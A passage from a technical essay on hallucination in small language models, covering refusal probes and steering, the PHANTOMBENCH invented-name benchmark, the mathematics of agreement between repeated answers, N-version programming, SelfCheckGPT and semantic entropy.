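| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the hidden state contains information about the coming refusal that the question alone does not provide. The margin rises to 9.6 points on only Qwen's post-cutoff questions, so the probe does more than separate old questions from new ones. Llama's margin is within the variation between test groups. Llama refused so many questions that a classifier had little to predict.

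Predicting whether an answer will be right is harder than predicting a refusal. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 2.4 points across all of ConfabQA but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. Kazei's explanation is that the hidden state must encode a refusal because refusing is the model's own next step, whereas correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model may not represent.

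Llama's hidden state was a better predictor of whether an answer was correct. Its probe had a margin of 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B reached only 5.8 points on PopQA, so again size was not the main factor. A Llama probe fitted to one set of questions also kept 81% of its advantage over guessing the most common outcome when Kazei applied it to the other sets. The Qwen and Gemma probes lost that advantage on average. A developer who runs Llama 3.2 3B could therefore use a probe to flag doubtful answers, given access to the hidden states and a few hundred questions with known answers.

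### Pushing a model toward refusal

To test whether the probe's direction influences refusals, Kazei added a multiple of it once, to the hidden state at the last prompt token, and then let the model write its answer as usual. The test used 30 post-cutoff questions that Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong, 30 that it had refused and 30 that it had answered correctly.

A push almost as large as the state itself made 97% of the wrong answers open with refusal phrasing, but only 30% became complete refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer. For example, Jacques Audiard directed *Emilia Pérez*, but the model named Luis Llosa before the push. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

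Kazei got much the same result without changing the hidden state. Forcing the answer to start with "As" produced refusals for 37% of the questions, and forcing "No" produced them for 27%. Pushing the hidden state therefore seems to do little more than choose the first word. The direction of the push did matter, since pushes of the same size in random directions led to refusals in at most 13% of cases. A developer who makes every answer start with a cautious phrase could expect most of the false answers to remain.

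A push away from refusal, at 1.2 times the size of the state, turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers. For most of the refused questions, then, the model evidently could not have supplied the fact anyway. The same push left 93% of the correct answers intact. Even the strongest push toward refusal, at 1.8 times the size of the state, left 53% of the correct answers correct, with the model giving the fact after a cautious opening. Kazei also tried a direction fitted to correctness. Adding it corrected 17% of the wrong answers, and so did subtracting it, so the effect depended on the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

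Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. A push about six times the size of its state turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals, while pushes smaller than the state turned only 30–40%. Llama had given just 12 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions, too few for a useful test.

The ConfabQA results have weaknesses that affect some claims more than others. The paper has a single author, who used one AI system to generate the questions and another to write the analysis code and the first draft. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all 784 using web searches and agreed with 87% of Qwen's grades, but it counted 467 wrong answers, compared with Qwen's 402. With Gemini's labels, the probe's margin over the classifier that uses only words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, so its size is uncertain.

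The reference answers are also unreliable. Nobody independently checked 384 of them before the experiments, and the other 400, all for post-cutoff questions, were unverified. A later automated audit of those 400 flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. In addition, 107 of the post-cutoff questions have dates before the stated cutoff, which may partly explain why Qwen answered 19.5% of the 400 correctly. These errors have little effect on the finding about refusals, because a wrong reference answer can't turn an attempted answer into a refusal. Gemini found only 12 refusals that the first grading had missed, so even if all 12 were replies to older questions, Qwen attempted at least 284 of the 296 older questions.

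### Familiar names and the default to refuse

Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something prompts it to refuse. Earlier research found that other models refuse unless something prompts them to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few components, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features responded to whether the model recognised a particular athlete or film. By adjusting these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

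The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, but their features still controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently attached refusal to an existing recognition signal. The features also disrupted later attention heads, which normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt.

Kazei summarises this result for Gemma 2 as a default refusal that known-entity features suppress. The same summary fits the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its default refusal counter-intuitive. On this account, a model fabricates when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports a related effect in GPT-5.6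 Luna, which filled in details missing from a text only for public figures it recognised, and did so more often when the instructions promised a bonus for specific answers.

Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B. One produced the "As" that opens refusals, and adding it changed the most probable first word to a refusal opener for all 30 wrong answers tested. No comparable feature marked a fabricated answer. This suggests that fabrication in this model is ordinary answering without the necessary fact, which would leave no separate signal to detect. The evidence is limited because the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

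### Names for things that do not exist

If familiarity matters, invented names should be a good test of refusal. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) has 62,411 of them, made up of 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 entities, such as festivals, elections and accidents. (The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, which doesn't match its table.) Any specific date or place a model gives for one of these is false, so the test doesn't need reference answers.

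Their program makes some terms by splitting real words and joining the pieces. For example, it turns "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaces the first word of "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". Other terms combine existing words in a new way. The program makes entity names by taking a common phrase from real names, such as "Methods in", and adding a rarer one from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human".

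The program then searches for each new name in Dolma, a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discards any it finds. It tries four patterns of capitalisation but otherwise counts only exact matches. It can still keep the name of something real if the collection doesn't mention that thing or words its name differently, or if the thing dates from after 2023. Two people rated samples of 50 invented terms and 60 invented entities alongside rare real ones. They found the invented names about as plausible as the real ones but rated the invented entities as less specific, at 2.64 on a five-point scale against 3.62.

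Jung and Gonen asked six models four kinds of question about every name. One was whether X exists, for example "Is X a real event?" The others were what X means, when it happened and where it took place, which all presume that X exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each model abstained. Abstaining included expressing doubt, suggesting a typo or asking for more context, as well as saying "I don't know". The figures below give the share of replies that treated the invented thing as real, averaged over the 17 categories of names.

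| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Averaged over the six models, the fabrication rate is 16% when the question asks whether the thing exists, 22% when it asks for a date, 29% for a place and 33% for a meaning. Most models fabricate more often when the question presumes that the thing exists. Asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and supplied a second name for the disaster. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because it confirmed 10% of the invented things when asked whether they existed but gave a date for only 1.4%.

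The meaning figures may overstate fabrication, because a model can sometimes infer a plausible meaning from the words in an invented term. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition. A model that explains it as skin inflammation caused by the drug is interpreting the words sensibly, but the benchmark may count this as a fabrication. Interpreting the words can't supply a date or place, so those columns are better evidence that a model is inventing facts.

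An abstention can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) included false information about related things. For example, Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but then described a 2017 train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

### More parameters, more inventions

To test the effect of size, Jung and Gonen asked five Qwen 3 models and two Llama 3 models the four kinds of question, using 1,200 of the invented entities and 1,060 of the terms. The last column shows the average across the four question types for terms.

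| Model | Entity: exists? | Entity: meaning | Entity: date | Entity: place | Terms, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.5% | 24.3% | 20.5% | 24.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 18.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
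| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% | 22.3% |

Among the Qwen models, fabrication falls steadily as size increases to 14 billion parameters, then rises. The 32B model gives false dates and places for invented entities more often than the 1.7B model. Llama 3 70B invents a place almost ten times as often as Llama 3 8B, but the two hardly differ when asked whether the entity exists. The larger Llama is about as good as the smaller one at denying an invented event when asked directly, but much more likely to accept it when the question presumes it happened.

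The experiment does not establish why. A larger model has learned more about the parts of an invented name, which may make the whole name seem familiar and gives the model more material for an answer. That would fit the account of known-entity features, but Jung and Gonen did not examine hidden states. They tested only one size above 14 billion parameters in each family, so the results don't show where the reversal begins or whether it is general. Extra training in a subject had no consistent effect. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated answers about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral 7B fabricated answers more often than the general Mistral model, at 76% compared with 67%.

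The results for Qwen 3 1.7B also qualify the ConfabQA finding. The model declined none of the older ConfabQA questions, but it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions about an invented entity's date, which do not ask about a recent year. Unfamiliar names may therefore also trigger refusals. Many of ConfabQA's older questions concern famous people and offices, so they rarely test this. However, the same model refused only 1.7% of PopQA, which includes obscure subjects. Kazei also used a narrower definition of refusal, turned off the model's reasoning text and limited answers to 64 tokens. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters.

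### From invented things to rare ones

Most people ask about things that exist, so the benchmark is more useful if models treat invented names much like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names with how often they abstained on rare concepts (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Eight models, four question types and two sets of names gave 64 pairs of abstention rates. The correlation was 0.755 between invented and rare concepts, and 0.322 between invented and common ones.

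Abstention rates for invented names and rare concepts are correlated, so a model and question type with a high rate for one tends to have a high rate for the other. The two rates can still differ widely. A model could abstain on 90% of invented names and only 40% of rare concepts, and the correlation could still be high if other models followed the same pattern. The comparison measured only abstention, so it doesn't show how many of the answers about rare concepts were true.

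The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing doubt or suggesting a typo. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said it had no particular date or place. This can be a correct reply, since a field such as nuclear chemistry has no exact founding date.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most reliably on invented names, but they also abstained relatively often on common concepts, so part of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain. Most of the models still abstained much more on invented names than on common concepts, so they distinguish between the two to some extent.

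### Asking whether it exists first

These results suggest a simple check for small models, which is to ask whether an event happened before asking when or where, and to skip the second question if the answer is no or uncertain. The first question should go in a separate conversation, because any date the model has already given would be part of its input and would imply that the event happened.

With this check, a false date gets through only if the model both confirms the invented thing and supplies a date for it. In the published results, Gemma 3 12B confirms 46.5% of invented things and dates 76.7%, so the check would cut the share given a false date from 76.7% to between 23% and 46.5%. The exact figure depends on how often the two errors coincide, which the averages don't show. The check could barely help Llama 3.1 8B, which dates only 1.4% of invented things without it.

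The check works best for models that answer accurately when asked whether something exists but still invent details about things that don't. The clearest case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model slightly too large to count as small. At its low reasoning setting, it confirmed 4.7% of the invented entities but gave a location for 80.4%. Asking for a location only after the model confirmed that an entity exists would reduce that 80.4% to at most 4.7%.

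A "yes" is also more reliable from some models than from others. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the names a user asks about are invented and that a model confirms 95% of the real ones. At Gemma 3 12B's error rate, about 5% of the names it confirms would still be invented, compared with about 0.6% at Qwen 3 8B's rate of 4.8%. The check also reduces coverage, because the user loses an answer whenever a model wrongly denies a real thing. This loss is probably largest for the more cautious models.

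The existence question also catches only fabricated answers about things that don't exist. The 1968 Academy Awards took place and Adam Kalai is a real person, so a correct "yes" would let through both the wrong actor and the wrong birthday.

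## What agreement between two answers shows

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a user could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one. Two matching dates would have been harder to interpret, because they could both be right or both be wrong. How strongly a match suggests that the date is right depends on how often each happens.

### The agreement formula

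Suppose two routes each give the right answer with probability $p$, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Both are right with probability $p^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$. Two wrong answers may still differ. The error agreement rate, $c$, is how often the routes give the same wrong answer, among the cases where both are wrong. They therefore agree on a wrong answer with probability $(1-p)^2c$, which gives

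$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agreement}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2\,c}.$$

A single answer is right with probability $p$, so agreement raises confidence only if this fraction is greater than $p$. Multiplying out gives $p > p^2+(1-p)^2c$. Subtracting $p^2$ from both sides and dividing by $(1-p)^2$ then gives

$$c<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each route is right half the time, the threshold for $c$ is 1, so agreement makes an answer more likely to be right unless wrong answers always match. If each is right only 10% of the time, $c$ has to be below 0.11. A less accurate model's errors therefore have to vary more for agreement to be evidence that its answer is right.

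### Asking for a birthday twice

Suppose a small model gets 30% of birthdays right, and someone asks it for 1,000 people's birthdays, twice each. On average, both answers are right for 90 people, one is right for 420, and both are wrong for 490. (The 30% figure and the guessing patterns below are illustrative assumptions.)

If the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, two of them match one time in 364, so $c$ is about 0.003. The 490 double errors then produce one or two false matches, and about 98.5% of the matching answers are right.

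Models may not guess so evenly. One of DeepSeek-V3's three answers was 1 January, a date that many forms and databases use as a placeholder. Suppose 40% of wrong guesses are 1 January and the rest are spread evenly over the other dates. When both answers are wrong, both are 1 January in $0.4^2$, or 16%, of cases, and matches on other dates add almost nothing. This gives about 79 false matches alongside the 90 true ones.

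| Wrong guesses | $c$ | Questions with agreement | Right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.003 | 9% | 98.5% |
| 40% on one default date | 0.16 | 17% | 53% |
| Just over 65% on one default date | 0.43 | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, a match adds nothing, because a single answer was already right 30% of the time.

The 53% averages two very different cases. If people are as likely to be born on 1 January as on any other day, and the model has memorized their birthdays equally well, a match on 1 January is correct about 0.3% of the time, while a match on any other date is correct more than 99% of the time. Knowing the model's default dates would therefore help, and asking it for the birthdays of a few dozen invented people might reveal them.

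Even with evenly spread guesses, showing only matching answers gives a coverage of 9% and withholds 210 of the 300 correct first answers. The first answer is right for 210 of the 909 people whose two answers disagree, so disagreement lowers confidence in it only from 30% to about 23%.

### Routes that know the same facts

The formula assumes that being right on one route is unrelated to being right on the other. In practice, both routes are likely to get Einstein's birthday right and an unknown person's wrong. Let $d$ be the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds $p^2$. The probability that both are wrong must exceed $(1-p)^2$ by the same amount, because each route is still right with probability $p$ overall. The formula becomes

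$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agreement}) = \frac{p^2+d}{p^2+d+\left((1-p)^2+d\right)c}.$$

In the most extreme case, the model always gives the right date for 300 of the 1,000 people and always guesses wrongly for the other 700, so $d$ is 0.21. With evenly spread guesses, matching answers are right 99.4% of the time and coverage rises from 9% to 30%. If two answers disagree, both are wrong. With the 1 January default, matching answers are right 73% of the time instead of 53%.

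The effect reverses for models that are right more than half the time. At $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.16$, the same extreme overlap lowers the probability from 99% to 96%. In either case, two routes that are right on the same questions can still be used to check each other if their wrong answers differ.

Errors on two routes are independent if an error on one doesn't make the same error on the other more likely. Even independent errors can match often, so $c$ can still be high. In the 1 January example, each wrong guess has a 40% chance of falling on that date, whatever the other guess was. If the second guess came from a model that instead gave 15 June in 40% of its wrong guesses, $c$ would drop from 0.16 to about 0.002.

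### Yes/no questions and rare names

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so $c$ is 1 and agreement helps only if each route is right more than half the time. Two random guesses agree half the time. If each route is right 30% of the time, agreement lowers the probability that the answer is right to about 16%. Asking twice whether an event is real is therefore a much weaker check than asking twice for its date.

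A question that asks for a name usually has more plausible wrong answers. If 20 actors could plausibly have won the 1968 award and wrong guesses spread evenly over the other 19, $c$ is about 0.05. With $p = 0.3$ again, two matching names are then right 78% of the time. If the answer is an obscure person's name, there could be thousands of plausible wrong answers, and a match would be even stronger evidence.

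Agreement can make an answer less credible when the model favors one wrong answer over the correct one. The earlier example used invented probabilities for the winner's first name of 0.5 for "Paul", 0.3 for "Rod" (the correct name) and 0.2 for "Warren". With these probabilities, two sampled names agree 38% of the time, but they are right in only 24% of those cases, compared with 30% for a single sampled name.

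### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known theorem about combining fallible judgments comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed majority votes between two options, such as a jury's choice between guilty and innocent. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, as an odd-sized group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards certainty.

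If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right only 22% of the time.

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result in 2001 to votes among many options, where the most popular answer wins. Each voter has to choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but doesn't have to be right more than half the time. In the birthday example, 30% of all answers are right and 28% are 1 January, so a large enough poll would find the right date. If 1 January made up half the wrong answers, it would be 35% of all answers, and a large poll would almost always choose it. Two matching answers would still be right 42% of the time, so collecting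 more answers can make the outcome worse.

Condorcet's condition that voters err independently is hard to satisfy. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same method or were distracted by the heat in the same room. Repeated answers from one language model can likewise share a mistake because the same parameters produced them.

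One repair is to assume that voters are independent only once the causes they share are held fixed. But some of those causes will be misleading, and voters may then be right less than half the time. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's conditions, which are that voters are independent and that each is right more than half the time.

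Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which larger groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where the shared evidence is misleading. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%, because more voters only make the wrong verdict more certain on the misleading questions. Under Condorcet's conditions, it would approach 100%.

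### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses in place of voters. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth* that when sources aren't very trustworthy, the degree to which their reports fit together may be all we have to go on. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can make that story highly probable. A false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so two false witnesses would seldom tell the same one, which means that $c$ in the formula is tiny.

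Lewis's argument suggests that agreement on a specific, improbable answer should count for more, even though such an answer is less likely to be true in the first place. Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology* has a chapter, *Testimony* (2003), on this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The two effects become visible if the calculation is for one particular answer. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any report, that this answer is true, and $q$ the share of wrong reports that give it when it is false. After two matching reports, the odds that it is true are

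$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p}{(1-p)\,q}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose each answer is about as common among wrong reports as among true answers, so that $q$ roughly equals $\pi$. After one report, the answer's low prior probability and its rarity as a mistake nearly cancel. After two matching reports, the rarity counts twice and the prior only once, so agreement on a rarer answer is more reliable. With $p = 0.3$, two reports that agree are right about 95% of the time if their answer is true in one case in 100, and about 99.5% of the time if it is true in one case in 1,000. This advantage disappears if the answer is rare as a fact but common as a mistake, like 1 January in the birthday example.

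Lewis also thought that each witness needed some credibility. In 1985, Laurence BonJour claimed instead that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a story even if none of them had any credibility alone. Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his proof that Lewis was right under two conditions. First, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. Second, neither report alone changes the probability of the claim.

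Under Bayes's theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Two reports that each triple the odds together multiply them by nine. A report that is equally likely either way has a factor of 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. For example, two models that choose birthdays at random agree on about one question in 365, and when they agree they are right about one time in 365, the same rate as one model alone.

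The exact meaning of independence matters. *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) notes that two independent testimonies are not always more trustworthy than one. They are if the crime "screens off" each testimony from the other, which is the first of Olsson's conditions. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, later rejected both conditions as interpretations of BonJour's view. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds another exception in agreement on incidental details. If two doubtful witnesses both mention, unprompted, that the thief dropped a green glove, their agreement suggests that both were there.

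Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that coherence raises confidence when the sources are independent and partially reliable, but it can't serve as a general measure of truth. They constructed two sets of reports for which the more probable set changes with the witnesses' reliability. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. A score for how well answers match therefore can't replace an estimate of how often the sources are right.

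Very extensive agreement can even be suspicious. Yirka (2016), in *Statistics suggests that unanimous agreement in witnessed events may be sign of an error*, reports research by teams in Adelaide and Angers that found unanimity improbable enough to point to a fault. Suppose witnesses identify the right person 80% of the time, but in 1% of cases a faulty line-up makes all of them choose the same innocent person. Ten unanimous witnesses are wrong about 9% of the time. With 30 witnesses the figure is about 89%, because 30 people who are each right 80% of the time would almost never all be right.

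### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same task, and the computer compares the outputs or takes the majority. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and engineers have tested that assumption directly.

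Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

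Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong results in borderline cases. All the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

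Comparing the programs was still useful. Groups of three failed on about 0.004% of inputs, much less often than the average single program. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a group failure rate of only about 0.0001%.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and inexperienced programmers. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time.

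Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can also cause failures on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined this pattern further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. In response to Joseph's objection, Knight and Leveson count a system that produces no result as having failed. That makes sense for a missile defence system, but a user who withholds a doubtful birthday loses much less. Joseph's distinction between failing together and giving the same wrong answer is the right one for cross-checking facts, and it is why the formula includes $c$. The distinction made little difference in this experiment, where voting on each output separately gave the same results.

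*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs' failures were not independent. Its co-authors include both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. The result supports Knight and Leveson's narrow claim that engineers can't assume independence. It doesn't settle whether a stricter development process would reduce shared failures, because neither experiment compared two processes on the same task.

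Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with them again. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the reliability safety-critical software requires. A standard of one failure in a billion hours means one failure in more than 100,000 years of operation. Small language models fail often enough to make measuring independence practical. If two independent routes are each 30% accurate, using both to ask for 500 known birthdays would produce about 245 cases where both answers are wrong, enough for a rough estimate of $c$.

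## Asking the same question several times

The easiest way to get a second answer is to ask the same model the same question again with sampling turned on. Most current methods that do this build on two papers, SelfCheckGPT from 2023 and semantic entropy from 2024. Both papers tested models that are now outdated, so their scores are of only historical interest, but later studies still use the two procedures as baselines.

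### Checking a biography sentence by sentence

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested whether invented details in a biography vary more between samples than learned ones. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 subjects, mostly people, at temperature 0. They then sampled 20 more passages per subject at temperature 1. They gave each sentence in the original passage a higher suspicion score the less the 20 samples supported it.

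SelfCheckGPT compares five ways of measuring whether the samples support a sentence. The one that needs the least computation finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, since a birthplace that appears in only one passage is probably invented. Another finds the most similar sentence in each sample. A more elaborate method turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The last two compare the sentence with each sample directly, either with a classifier trained to recognise contradictions or by prompting ChatGPT to judge whether the sample supports the sentence.

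Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. The first two columns below give the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). For false sentences, this is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged as the check flags more sentences. Random scores would get 73.0, because 73% of the sentences are false, counting those that are only partly wrong. The last column gives the correlation between each method's average score for a passage and the human average.

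| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| Samples: most similar sentence | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Samples: multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Samples: rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Samples: contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
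| Samples: ChatGPT prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The two direct comparisons clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, but the other three methods did not always do so. All three were worse at detecting false sentences than a score that uses the least probable token and requires only one passage.

GPT-3 fabricated 32 of the passages from start to finish, and these are relatively easy to detect. When Manakul and colleagues left them out and looked only for entirely wrong sentences, the best variant scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scores. Picking out an invented sentence in an otherwise reasonable passage is much harder than the main results suggest.

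With 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation for the ChatGPT prompt fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Checking a passage against the samples takes more computation than generating them. A passage had eight sentences on average, so checking it against 20 samples takes about 160 yes/no questions. Small models may not be able to answer these questions, since LLaMA and a weaker version of GPT-3 failed at the task in early trials. On a phone, the contradiction classifier or the word count would be more realistic.

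### Semantic entropy

Short answers are easier to compare than biographies, but they can still express the same fact in different words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a four-step method that accounts for this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. A separate answer at temperature 0.1 serves as the model's actual reply.
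2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c),$$

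where $P(c)$ is the total for group $c$. If token probabilities aren't available, a discrete version uses the share of the answers in each group instead, and it performs about as well.

Suppose a model answers the 1968 Best Actor question ten times. Seven answers name one actor, two name another and one names a third. The discrete entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80,$$

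in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If every answer had its own wording, a calculation that treated each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30, despite the seven that agree. The result of 0.80 is the same whether those seven name Rod Steiger or someone else.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets covering trivia, Wikipedia, Google searches, life sciences and school arithmetic. Four of the models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the other two had 40 and 70 billion. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.687. Showing the model its own samples and asking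 whether the main answer was true gave 0.698. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, so the method worked about as well for small models as for large ones.

The grouping step can introduce errors. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Refusals also complicate the method, because ten replies of "I don't know" have an entropy of zero. In a separate test on biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers assigned the maximum entropy if more than half the samples contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

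A small model that runs offline can't call GPT-3.5 to group its answers. For names and dates, a developer could instead convert all answers to one format and compare the text.

### Temperature and the number of samples

With greedy decoding, repeated answers match whether or not the model has learned the answer, while a very high temperature makes even well-learned answers vary. The table shows both effects for two invented distributions over three names. In the uncertain case, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier example with Paul, Rod and Warren. In the well-learned case, they are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

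| Temperature | Entropy, uncertain | Entropy, well-learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

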